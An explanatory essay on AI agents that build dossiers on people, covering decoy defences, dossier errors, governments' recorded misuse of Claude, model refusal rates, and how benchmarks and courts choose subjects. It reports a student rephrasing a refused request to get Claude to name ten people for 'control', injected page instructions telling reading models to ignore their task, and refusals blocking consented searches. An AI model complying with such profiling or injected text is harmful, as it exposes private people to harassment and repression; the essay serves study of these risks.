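Since people cannot delete what others have posted about them, some might try to plant false information instead. Paleka and colleagues tested this with one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, the false information included a research paper acknowledgement thanking an invented girlfriend, a changed birth year and home town on a social network, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent compared these with other sources and noted in its dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring some details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking.

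Chen and colleagues tried a more technical defence. They added instructions to personal web pages telling any language model reading them to ignore its task, and they planted invented personal data. Across four models, these measures disrupted the agent or got a false fact into its results in at most 0.23% of attempts.

Neither test shows that better decoys would fail. The first used mild false details about one person, and the second used a method from earlier research without adapting it to IcebergExplorer. But in both cases the true information was still online, and an agent that compares sources will usually find more of it than false information that one person has had time to invent. A more elaborate false trail would also mislead friends, employers and anyone else who looked the person up.

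### Why errors are a harm of their own

Almost 97% of the volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues found at least one error in their dossier, which is consistent with the high ratings they gave for accuracy. The researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail and found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error. A dossier of 12,800 words probably contains more claims than that.

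Many errors are trivial. In one dossier, the agent mistook the Facebook page of a family's cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. But another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed had the potential to cause serious harm. At these rates, a dossier of 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, of which roughly one could cause serious harm. An operator who produced such dossiers on a thousand people would generate more than a thousand false statements that could cause serious harm.

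False statements in a dossier are more believable when the rest is accurate. An employer who checked five random claims from a 300-claim dossier in which 3% were false would have an 86% chance of finding all five correct, and might then trust the other 295. The volunteers could point out mistakes because the researchers showed them their dossiers, but a job applicant rejected without explanation would never learn that there was anything to correct.

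A false dossier can harm people even if they have nothing to hide. Leaving few traces online does not protect them, and may even increase the risk, because an agent then has less information to distinguish them from others with the same name.

Mistaken identifications can also hurt uninvolved people. In the Hacker News experiment, 25 identifications named the wrong person. If those posts had exposed misconduct at a company, the company might have punished an innocent employee while the real author stayed hidden. An operator can reduce such mistakes by requiring more confidence before accepting a name, but will then identify fewer people. A harasser, or a government looking for dissidents, may prefer to accept more wrong names, since the mistakes harm other people.

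## Recorded misuse, and what AI companies refuse

Governments have used AI models to write dossiers on dissidents, clergy and private citizens. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and can examine what a suspicious account asked them to do. Two other cases from 2026 are less well documented: a chatbot that disclosed a performer's legal name, and a search tool for investigators that its maker is still testing.

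### Dossiers written with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them worked much like a search agent: an operator whom Anthropic links to Iran started with a list of targets and used Claude to run an automated tool that gathered public information about them. The tool profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, inside and outside government.

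A Chinese religious-affairs office used Claude to write dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The office's templates asked for each person's scandals and for *zhuāshǒu*, a term for leverage. The subjects included private citizens, such as an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. According to Anthropic, a single office now produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts.

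In another Chinese case, a police academy student got guidance from Claude that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Control could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or closely monitoring their movements and communications.

In one case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to identify people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude profiled them for weaknesses such as money trouble or separation from family. The operator, who knew no Arabic, then used Claude to write to some of them in Syrian dialect and offer payment for information.

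Non-government groups did this too. People working for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to build psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals inside Iran. Officials were also among the targets. An operator linked to the United Arab Emirates compiled files on members of the European Parliament.

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of these cases that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the people in the dossiers belonged to groups that these governments had watched for years. The cases show that falling costs let a government investigate more members of a group it already distrusts. They are weaker evidence that anyone is profiling the average person, though an office that can investigate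 thousands of people a month could also include some who matter little to it.

Some of the dossiers also used information that no search agent could reach. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from about 25 million SIM cards. It can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that component. Because these records were not public, the people in them had relied for protection on the law and the effort of analysing so much data, rather than on practical obscurity.

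Anthropic could read the operators' requests and Claude's replies, so its account of what they did with the model is credible. It knows less about who the operators were. In the Syrian case, for example, it has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so they don't indicate how common such profiling is.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the account to S2T, a surveillance vendor, partly because the platform resembled one described in a leaked brochure that journalists had found in 2023. The platform was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had infiltrated private groups or hacked devices, as the brochure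 advertised.

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, respond to Anthropic's findings. They urge AI companies to do more to stop governments from using their models against people abroad. The anoni.net community summarises their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). All the cases they discuss come from Anthropic, so their commentary does not corroborate its account. The researchers point out that Anthropic has not shown that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

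The researchers also point out that, even with Anthropic's bans, the people in the dossiers may never learn that the dossiers exist. Google and Apple warn their own users when a government attacks their accounts, but a person profiled with Claude may not be a Claude user. The researchers therefore suggest that AI companies warn the affected communities.

### A performer's name and a police prototype

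CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that in early 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film actress who had used a stage name since 2012. She wrote on X that her legal name became public only after Grok disclosed it, and that other AI scrapers had since spread her private information across the internet. The case did not involve a government, and no one has shown that it involved a plan to harm someone.

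It is unclear how Grok obtained the name. If it was on some little-read page, Grok ended her practical obscurity. If it was not linked to her stage name anywhere online, Grok must have inferred the link or used another source. Either way, she could not undo the disclosure, because copies were already circulating. It is also unclear whether the person who prompted Grok meant harm, but a question asked out of curiosity would have exposed her just as badly.

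Chen and colleagues analysed similar complaints in a social media discussion about AI search tools that had compiled students' details without permission. The case drew 2,159 comments, and people described distress and targeted doxing (exposing someone's personal details online). Nobody checked the individual accounts, so they remain allegations. In their own case studies, the researchers found that AI tools still displayed profiles, sometimes with phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. They reported the problems to the platforms, and only one indicated that it intended to address them.

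Clearview AI supplies police with face recognition that compares an uploaded photograph with a huge database of images from the public internet. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, relays a *WIRED* report that the company is testing a prototype assistant called InquiryIQ. It takes a possible match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Clearview says that it has not released the tool to law enforcement and that investigators would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found each piece of information.

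InquiryIQ matters because it could start from a face. The agents described so far need a name or written posts, so they are little use against a stranger in a crowd. Starting from a face also adds a source of error. If the face match is wrong, the assistant will search for the wrong person, and it may find plenty of accurate information about that person.

### What the companies prohibit

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits "non-consensual surveillance and profiling", which the company says includes profiling, scoring or building dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. The general rule depends on consent and does not distinguish between officials and private individuals. Taken literally, it would allow the dossiers on the volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study but forbid a newspaper's profile of a minister who had not consented. Claude usually cannot check whether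 a person has consented, so it has to judge from the request.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. These requests make up a meaningful share of the activity the company investigates. Looking up where someone works could also be innocent or abusive.

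According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want developers to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority risk and to test for them before releasing a model, as they do for cyberattacks. Anthropic has developed tests of a related skill, locating people from fragmentary information, and reports that models are consistently improving. However, it designed those tests to study military targeting, and they measure only what a model can do, so a model's score doesn't show whether it would agree to find someone's former partner.

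Anthropic bans accounts when it discovers violations, but a ban does not necessarily end the operation. Klein told Axios that some operators had switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement hindered them. Banning the consultant stopped further development of the Malian platform with Claude, but the finished system kept working because it runs on local models.

### How often models refused

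Chen and colleagues tested commercial models on the 30 conference authors who had consented to take part. The table gives the share of profiling attempts that each model declined.

| Model | No web search | Web search | Search and extended reasoning | Deep research mode | Inside IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
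| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Deep research modes, which run many searches and write a long report, are the commercial products most like agents that profile people. Gemini's deep research mode refused all 30 requests, while those of Perplexity, Meta AI, Qwen and Doubao refused none. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nothing when it had ordinary search and extended reasoning, and it refused for only one of 30 people when it powered IcebergExplorer. The refusals therefore probably had more to do with how Google set up its deep research product than with the model. Such a safeguard stops casual users of the product but not someone who builds an agent on the same model.

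The models refused most often when they had no web access and could do the least damage. They had only their training to rely on, and at most 7% of the facts they reported were correct. Some of those refusals may have occurred only because the model had no information about the person. With search and extended reasoning, GPT-4o never refused, and 92% of the facts it reported were correct.

These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The sample is also so small that one refusal changes a result by more than three percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that adding an instruction to refuse had almost no effect.

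Counting refusals misses partly helpful answers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tested 17 requests to target individuals, including by inferring a home address and unmasking an anonymous account. For one profiling request, ChatGPT outlined how an investigator could combine public records with social media to infer likely addresses and daily routines. For another, about classifying people's politics in bulk, it described suitable methods but declined to supply a working program. Those methods would have been useful guidance for a programmer, though a beginner might have been stuck without the program.

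Anthropic's cases come from actual misuse. Claude initially refused to produce a surveillance report for the police academy student, who rephrased the request and got the guidance naming ten people. Claude also refused two Iranian security units when they openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but it still helped with many of their surveillance tools, including one that matched phone numbers to identities. It did not resist another operation's requests over many sessions. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

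### Harmless requests that look the same

Companies could make their models refuse more often, but people also complain that models refuse harmless requests. Scientists, for example, print their email addresses on papers so that readers can write to them, and withholding such an address protects nobody. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, all 30 subjects had consented, so every refusal blocked a search that its subject had approved. Broad refusals would also stop people from investigating themselves. Chen and colleagues built IcebergExplorer partly to help people see what a stranger could learn about them, which would be impossible with a model that refused every search for a private person's name.

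A journalist checking a source, a recruiter checking a candidate and a stalker looking for a former partner can all ask a model where a named person works, using the same words. The model could ask for a reason, but the stalker can claim to be a recruiter.

A model could instead decide based on which fact is requested, giving out an office address but withholding a home address. This would handle the researcher's email address well. It would work less well against aggregation, because an agent can infer a home address from facts that look harmless, as one did from a volunteer's family email domain.

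Pundyk and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious combinations of activity. A request to monitor someone's social media might be innocent, but it becomes more suspicious if the same user also asks for the person's location, political leanings and personal weaknesses. This approach would not flag the email request, and it might have caught several of the operations Anthropic describes. However, it would also flag some reporters investigating a corrupt official. People running such operations could avoid it by splitting the work across several accounts or AI companies.

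People who have studied or experienced this kind of profiling disagree about how strict models should be. Daniel Paleka told CyberScoop that he does not generally think AI should limit its users, but that in this case one person's freedom ends where another's begins. After seeing what the agent had found about them, 42% of the volunteers in his December 2026 study favoured refusal as the usual response, 14% favoured help and 44% chose neither. Reading a dossier about themselves probably made refusal more appealing, but people who volunteer for an investigation are probably less worried about privacy than most.

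## Choosing whose lives to use as test material

To measure how well an agent researches people, or how often it refuses to, benchmark designers have to choose whom it will research. They have used ministers, athletes, volunteers, forum users and fictional people, and some have avoided people altogether. The choice affects privacy. It also changes what a score means, because each group leaves different traces and offers different ways to check an answer.

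| Test subjects | What the test measures | Source of the reference answers | Who bears the privacy cost | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public officials | Searching the live web for scattered career facts | Government records, hand-built datasets, facts pooled from many searches | Officials, and relatives named on the same pages | How exposed people without official records are |
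| Anyone with an encyclopedia article | Recalling, checking or updating well-documented facts | Wikipedia or its database, Wikidata | The people described, including some who have left public life | Finding facts that nobody has collected yet |
| Consenting volunteers | What a stranger could learn about a private person | The volunteers | Volunteers, who agreed, and their relatives, who did not | How exposed people who would never volunteer are |
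| Invented people | Reading, extraction and inference | The designer, who made up the facts | Nobody, unless the designer copied a real life | Searching, and telling namesakes apart on the web |
| Long-dead people | Searching archives and old printed sources | Scholarly biographies, civil and parish registers | Hardly anyone, occasionally descendants | Use of social media, current addresses and other recent traces |
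| Pseudonymous accounts with known owners | Re-identification | Links that the owners published | The owners, and anyone the agent names by mistake | The risk to people who hide carefully |
| No people | Gathering and reconciling evidence, calculating | Company filings and official documents | Almost nobody | Recognising a person and piecing together a private life |

### Officials and people with encyclopedia entries

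Political scientists have long catalogued officials by hand, so a benchmark designer can check an agent's answers against existing records. According to Zhu and colleagues, one dataset of cabinet ministers in 141 countries took more than 30 research assistants over five years. Such records are still incomplete. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same encyclopedia pages that research assistants had used to record the careers of 197 Chinese officials. The best models found 9 to 10 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants had. An agent scored only against the assistants' records would have lost points for some correct answers.

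PolitNuggets avoids this problem by adding any supported fact that an agent finds to its pool of reference answers. Zhu checked 2,243 of the pooled facts with a separate search service and found that 82 (3.7%) were wrong. But a pool leaves out anything that nobody found. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) similarly pooled what an agent and human searchers found for ten scholars, so its recall figure could not account for pages that every search missed.

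The effect can be large. Suppose the web holds 100 facts about a minister, all the searches together find 60 of them, and one agent finds 45. Its reported recall is 45/60, or 75%, although it found only 45% of the facts on the web. This matters little for ranking agents, since all of them are scored against the same 60 facts, but it could seriously mislead someone who wants to know how much an agent can uncover about a person.

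An encyclopedia covers far more people than a list of ministers, and its articles can serve as ready-made answers. FActScore (2023) splits a biography written by a language model into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. This works for catching invented facts, but it would penalize a search agent for finding true information that Wikipedia lacks, whereas PolitNuggets rewards such finds.

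*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses public figures and organisations to test an agent's memory rather than its ability to search. The benchmark contains 892 facts from Wikidata that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as someone's team, employer or political party. For example, an agent may have stored that the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and, later, that he rode for TotalEnergies. When asked for his current team, it should answer TotalEnergies. A common retrieval method, which picks the stored sentence most similar to the question, returned an outdated answer 53% of the time. The benchmark uses Wikidata's dates to determine the correct answer, so no person has to mark the results.

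Murshed argues that hiding the names would remove the problem under study, which concerns the current value of a fact about a named person or organisation. This is only partly convincing, because the project also includes a generator of artificial entities whose values change over time, so invented people could have tested the basic failure. Real names matter more for the harder part of the benchmark, where later sentences use a surname or another short form that several people may share.

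StaleBench contains only facts about its subjects that Wikidata had already published, and its 2020 cut-off prevents it from tracking where they work today. But because of the cut-off, someone who stood for office in 2012 and then returned to private life keeps their old party label in every copy of the data. Party affiliation is one of the nine kinds of fact in the benchmark, and some privacy laws treat it as sensitive.

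Fame also makes results harder to interpret, because a model may have learned about a well-known person in training. Murshed measured this by asking two models the questions without giving them any stored facts. They answered 9% and 24% correctly.

### Invented people, and invented interviews with real ones

LongBioBench consists of artificial biographies. According to Zhu, researchers use them to test how models understand long texts, reason about them and write trustworthy answers. SynthPAI is an artificial dataset for testing how well models infer personal details, such as income or location, from what someone writes. In both cases the designers know every correct answer because they created it. They can lengthen a biography or add a misleading detail and measure the effect, and they can publish all the data.

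An invented person, however, has no web trail. A search agent looking for one would find nothing, or would find a real person with the same name and start profiling them. A designer could build a small artificial web for the agent to search, but would have to invent the outdated pages, misspelt names and half-relevant results that make real searches difficult. Tests on invented people therefore measure how well an agent reads much better than they measure how well it searches.

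Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to get the advantages of both by writing invented interviews with real people:

1. They collected people who had hosted question-and-answer sessions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and had linked to a page about themselves. This left 822 people.
2. A language model extracted facts about each person from the linked pages.
3. Another model used those facts to write an interview about the person's use of AI at work, hinting at identifying details without stating them.
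4. Reviewers checked interviews that two models had flagged, and the researchers removed all personal names.

An agent then had to name the person behind each interview, with r/IAmA blocked from its search results. Thirty evaluators who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

The five best model configurations named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models named 15% to 28% without web access. Wen and Li could separate memory from search because they knew the right names and had logged every query. In some successful runs, a model called Kimi K3 put the person's name into a query before any search result could have supplied it. With search turned off, it still correctly named 81% of those people, but only 25% of the people whose names had first appeared in a search result. A benchmark on officials needs the same comparison, because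 reciting a minister's career from memory doesn't show that a model can find facts.

Because the correct names were known, the test also exposed a weakness in how success is usually measured. When instructed to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, but its searches had brought up the person's name in 62% of the interviews. A benchmark that scored only final answers would have counted this as perfect protection.

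The invented interviews are still unsafe to publish because each one points to a real person, who never gave the answers it contains. Wen and Li have withheld both the interviews and the names, and plan a hosted service where other researchers can run tests under controlled access.

The success rate also depends heavily on who is in the sample. Before building AgentDoxx, its developers tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews published by Anthropic and found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. This rate is not directly comparable with the AgentDoxx results, because the methods differed and nobody could confirm the interviewees' real identities. But someone who has hosted a public question session and runs a personal website is plainly easier to find than the average interviewee.

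### Volunteers and account owners

Volunteers can supply answers that exist nowhere else, and they know what an agent has missed. Paleka and colleagues compared agents with private investigators using 88 questions fixed in advance, 爱范儿 reports, so an unanswered question counted against the agent. A pool of search results could not have guaranteed that.

The drawback of using volunteers is a small sample. That comparison covered seven people, while PolitNuggets covers 400. If people varied equally in both groups, an average over seven would have a sampling error about 7.6 times as large (the square root of 400/7). Recruiting more volunteers would reduce that error, but the sample would still exclude people who refuse to take part.

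Other researchers can seldom reuse dossiers on volunteers. A dossier that exposes an affair cannot go into a public dataset, and deleting the volunteer's name offers little protection because agents are good at working out who a dossier describes. Paleka and colleagues also kept their agent private because of the risk of misuse. A laboratory testing a newer model therefore has to recruit its own volunteers, and a higher score may come from volunteers who are easier to research rather than from a better model.

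Consent can also be limited to particular sources. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues describe an agent that profiles consenting people using only public data they have authorised. A stranger would not keep to those sources, so the design suits a tool that people run on themselves better than a measurement of their exposure.

Pseudonymous accounts can supply a larger sample if their owners have already revealed who they are. When Lermen and colleagues removed identifying details from such accounts, they kept the names of people connected to the owner, reasoning that these were too broad to identify the owner on their own. Decisions like this determine how hard the test is. Removing too little lets a single search solve the task, while removing too much leaves a profile that no longer resembles what a real pseudonymous user would reveal.

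Such owners are easier to identify than most, but Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other users, because a well-calibrated agent should not guess wrongly more often on an average profile. This argument depends on the agent recognising when it has too little evidence. A vague profile fits more people, and an agent tuned on talkative users may be too confident about a quiet one.

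The researchers' other approach was to split one user's posts into two halves and match them. This works for any user, including those who have never revealed their identity, and the correct match is known for certain. However, two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's professional account resembles a secret one. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to unmask any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, so their tests on those sites leave out the people who would be harmed most by being identified.

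### The long dead, and no people at all

Long-dead people have left real traces and have little privacy to lose. None of the benchmarks described here relies on them, although PolitNuggets draws on ministers who served as far back as 1966, some of whom have probably died. A test on nineteenth-century engineers, for example, could use archives, digitised newspapers and published biographies, and would still involve namesakes and conflicting dates. But the engineers left no posted photographs or website registrations, so researchers would learn little from the test about the traces that expose people now. Families may also object if an agent uncovers an illegitimate birth or a hereditary illness.

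A benchmark can avoid the problem entirely by covering companies instead of people. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 research tasks on different industries. Each task applies the same eight questions to eight companies or similar entities, which makes 6,400 answers in all. One question about Chinese electric-car makers asks for each company's gross profit per vehicle. The agent usually has to combine figures from several documents to answer.

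Domain experts wrote the reference answers and recorded their sources. They ranked company filings and final regulations highest, then formal research and statistics, then reputable media and analysts' reports, and informal sources last. The nine models scored between 17% and 33%.

Failures to find information caused only 12% to 14% of the errors. Most of the rest came from incomplete calculations, false precision or poor handling of conflicting sources. These results don't show that finding facts about people is nearly as easy. Only one question in eight asks for a figure that a company states directly, and large companies publish their accounts in predictable places, while private individuals don't publish comparable records of their relationships.

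One of Xie and colleagues' scoring rules would be useful in tests on people. When no authoritative source discloses a figure, they give full marks for answering "not available" with a justification and none for a precise number. A biography benchmark with this rule would reward an agent for leaving a gap in someone's career when it has no evidence for that period, instead of inventing a year of unemployment.

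### How people-search benchmarks treat private persons

Commercial people search looks for people who fit a description, such as a recruiter's request for senior machine-learning engineers at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark's designer therefore chooses the queries but not the people, and nobody can ask those people for consent before the search returns their names.

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026), by a team from the search company Lessie and two Canadian universities, contains 119 such queries for recruiting, sales, and finding experts or online influencers. A language model breaks each query into conditions, such as employer and location, and checks on the live web whether each returned person meets them. The benchmark compares four products and accepts at most 15 results per query from each, so a full run could check up to 7,140 results, with some people appearing more than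 once. Most queries have no fixed list of correct answers.

The method does not distinguish between public figures and private people, and its scoring rewards disclosure. A third of the overall score depends on how useful each profile is. Two parts of that third, together worth two-ninths of the overall score, cover how complete the profile is, including contact details, and whether the user can contact or shortlist the person without further research. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, did worst on usefulness, partly because its reports typically lacked structured contact information. A product that withheld private phone numbers would lose marks in the same way.

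Lessie's own product came first with 65.2 out of 100, ahead of the search company Exa's product with 55.0. The model that checked the results had no information about which product had supplied them, which protects against one kind of bias. But Lessie helped choose the queries and define what counts as a good profile.

Exa has released a benchmark of 1,400 queries based on people's roles to promote a search service that indexes more than a billion people. Exa's *People Search Reference* describes the index as public professional profiles gathered from LinkedIn, company pages and other sources, and updated weekly. The vast majority of people in an index that large must be private individuals. Most of them have published a job title somewhere, and a recruiter can reasonably use it to find them, but they did not publish it to help a company test its search engine.

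People search could instead be tested on public officials. A query for transport ministers who trained as engineers would test the same matching skill, and public records could supply the answers. This test would be less useful to a company selling recruitment software, whose customers want to know how well the software finds engineers who have never held office.

### Matching the subjects to the question

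The main trade-off is between realism and data that other researchers can check. Volunteers give the most valid answers about private life, but they are few and self-selected, and their data usually has to stay closed. Data about invented people can be published in full, but they have no real web trail. Officials have real trails and many public, checkable facts, which explains their appeal, but the easiest facts to check are the least private.

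An evaluator can start from what the test needs to establish and choose the least intrusive subjects that can establish it:

1. To find out whether an agent can plan research, reconcile sources and admit that an answer is unavailable, use companies.
2. If the question is how well a model reads a text or infers personal details from it, use invented people and publish the whole dataset.
3. When the test requires a live search for real people but not recent traces, consider the long dead. Encyclopedia subjects suit tests of memory and updating, provided that the designer measures what the models already know.
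4. To compare search agents on living people at scale, use officials, with one run without web access and scores limited to facts connected with their public role.
5. Only a question about re-identification justifies using accounts whose owners have revealed themselves. The researchers should withhold the names and the working agent, and report wrong identifications as well as correct ones.
6. If the evaluator needs to know what an agent can reveal about private persons, no other group can replace volunteers. They should set the questions before the search begins, see the results and be able to withdraw, and the researchers should keep the dossiers closed.

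## Deciding which officials and which facts to include

A benchmark limited to public officials needs one rule for choosing people and another for choosing facts about them. Otherwise, "official" could mean anyone from a prime minister to a clerk who stamps passports, and the facts about a prime minister could include details about their children. PolitNuggets is fairly strict about which people it includes but much looser about which facts.

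### How courts decide who counts as public

Courts developed their tests to settle libel suits, disputes over photographs and requests to remove search results. They are still useful to benchmark designers because judges had to explain why the public may know more about some people than others.

In US libel law, a public official who sues must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In *Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966), the former supervisor of a county ski area in New Hampshire had sued over a newspaper column about its management. The Supreme Court said that public officials include, at the very least, government employees who have, or appear to have, "substantial responsibility for or control over the conduct of governmental affairs". The post must also attract scrutiny apart from any that the accusation brings, because otherwise a newspaper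 could turn a clerk into a public official by accusing the clerk of something.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) deals with people outside government. Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead, and a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society called Gertz a communist. The Supreme Court treated him as a private person, even though he had written books and served on city housing committees. It said that people become public figures through general fame or by stepping into a particular controversy, and that the second group are usually public figures only on that subject. The justices reasoned that public figures have accepted scrutiny and can usually get the press to carry their reply.

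The American tests help more with choosing people than with choosing facts, because both cases concern how hard it should be to win a libel suit. A senator is plainly a public official under *Rosenblatt*, but that doesn't settle whether a stranger may collect the senator's medical history.

The European Court of Human Rights considers the person and the fact together. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), it found that Germany had failed to protect Princess Caroline of Monaco from magazines that printed photographs of her daily life. She held no official function. In a second case in 2012, the court accepted a magazine's use of a photograph of her on a skiing holiday, because the article discussed how the family was behaving while her father, the reigning prince, was ill. The judges considered:

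- whether the publication contributed to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person was, and what the report was about
- how the person had behaved towards the press before
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- the circumstances in which the photographer took the picture

Princess Caroline was equally famous in both cases, so fame cannot explain the different results.

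The test closest to the work of a search agent comes from *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU Court of Justice let people ask search engines to drop certain results for their names. The judges were concerned that searching for a name gives anyone a more or less detailed profile of that person. They added that a request might fail if the person played a role in public life. In guidelines later that year, Europe's data-protection regulators wrote that politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually play such a role. As a rule of thumb, the regulators asked whether access to the information would protect the public against improper public or professional conduct. They considered information about a public figure's health and family normally private.

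### Clerks, councillors, candidates and former ministers

Most junior civil servants fail these tests. In a 2022 ruling on Lithuanian declarations of interests (case C-184/20, available on BAILII), the EU Court of Justice listed the relevant factors as a person's rank, administrative powers and control over public money. A passport clerk has little of any of these. A junior purchasing officer who chooses contractors has low rank but does control money, so the public has an interest in the contracts but not in the officer's biography.

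Designers also can't simply copy a legal list of officials. The Lithuanian law required public declarations from ministers and judges, as well as from dentists and pharmacists at many public clinics. A benchmark built on that list could describe its subjects as people with public duties and still include many who lead largely private lives.

Local councillors are elected and vote on public spending, so their votes, committee posts and declared interests are public. But an agent searching the web for a village councillor may find only a few sets of minutes and far more about the councillor's family, job and hobbies. If a benchmark rewards facts that Wikipedia lacks, the agent earns credit for nearly everything it finds about this person. A designer who can draw on thousands of national politicians has little reason to include village councillors.

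A strict "officials only" rule excludes candidates who have never held a government post, even though voters need to know about them. In *Monitor Patriot Co. v. Roy* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied the libel rule for officials to a Senate candidate whom a newspaper had called a former bootlegger. It held that an accusation of crime, however old, is always relevant to fitness for office. But many candidates lose and go back to being teachers or shopkeepers, so a benchmark that includes candidates should cover only what they did and said as candidates.

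For officials long out of office, a time limit works better on facts than on people. A benchmark should keep what a minister did in office and leave out later life unless it involves another public role or a connection with the old one. For example, it should include a former energy minister's job at an oil company but not the same person's guesthouse. The Court in *Rosenblatt* accepted that someone might be so far removed from a former post that the public no longer had enough interest in how they had done the job, and Lithuania's ethics commission takes a declaration off its website if a former declarant asks. Neither is a good reason to erase a minister's decisions, which historians may need fifty years later.

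### Why office does not open a whole life

The Lithuanian case concerned a man who headed an environmental organisation that received public money. The country's ethics commission found that he had broken the law by not declaring his private interests. The commission accepted that he was not an official but argued that his administrative powers brought him under the law. He replied that publishing a declaration would invade his privacy and that of anyone he had to name in it.

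The EU Court of Justice agreed that fighting corruption was a legitimate reason for Lithuania to demand declarations, and that officials whose interests are visible have more reason to act impartially. The judges then considered which facts served that aim. They accepted that the state might publish the declarant's outside businesses, memberships and gifts worth more than €150, depending on how much power the declarant had. They did not accept publishing the names of partners and close relatives, or a list of every transaction above €3,000. The website could say "spouse" and describe the spouse's relevant interests without giving a name.

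The Court gave several reasons for treating the publication of names as a serious intrusion. Relatives do not make public decisions, so the case for exposing them is weaker. Anyone on the internet could read the declarations for any purpose, including crime. Aggregating the published facts could also produce a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

A spouse's name can also reveal a person's sexual orientation. If a man called Tomas lists his spouse as Jonas in a declaration, readers can infer his orientation even if neither man has stated it. The Court held that data which reveal sexual orientation indirectly get the same special protection as data which state it. Disclosing a spouse's name is also dangerous for some people in some countries, so a benchmark designer can't include a field just because its label, such as "spouse", sounds harmless.

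The ruling is limited because it concerned compulsory publication by a state body and a man much less powerful than a cabinet minister. The Court expressly allowed for more disclosure about people with more important duties. But a minister's seniority doesn't give their relatives a public role, so the Court's reasoning about them applies at every rank.

### How PolitNuggets fares under both rules

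Members of Congress and cabinet ministers clearly pass the tests for people while they are in office. Former ministers are less straightforward, because the WhoGov records from which Zhu sampled ministers run from 1966 to 2023, and he describes no cut-off for how long ago someone left office. The sample could therefore include a person who ran a ministry for six months in 1970 and has lived privately since. Under the instructions, the agent must also assume a person is alive unless it finds definitive evidence of death, and trace the person's whole career between the ages of 18 and 65.

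Only the choice of names limits the benchmark to officials. The query template has slots for a name, a country, an occupation and a year, and it describes any person named as "a political or public figure". The agent has no instruction to stop if that person never held office.

Zhu justifies covering officials on the grounds that their careers are public, but the template goes well beyond careers. It has fields for the city or county of birth, every school from primary level onward, periods of unemployment, and the names of spouses, grandparents, parents, children and siblings. It has no field for home addresses or health, and for relatives it includes only the name and relationship, but those details are still not career information.

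The published example on Erik Solheim gives an idea of how much the relatives matter to a score:

| Type of fact | Facts in the reference answer | At least partly found by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | 4 |
| Party | 6 | 5 |
| Career | 18 | 11 |
| Relatives | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 28 |

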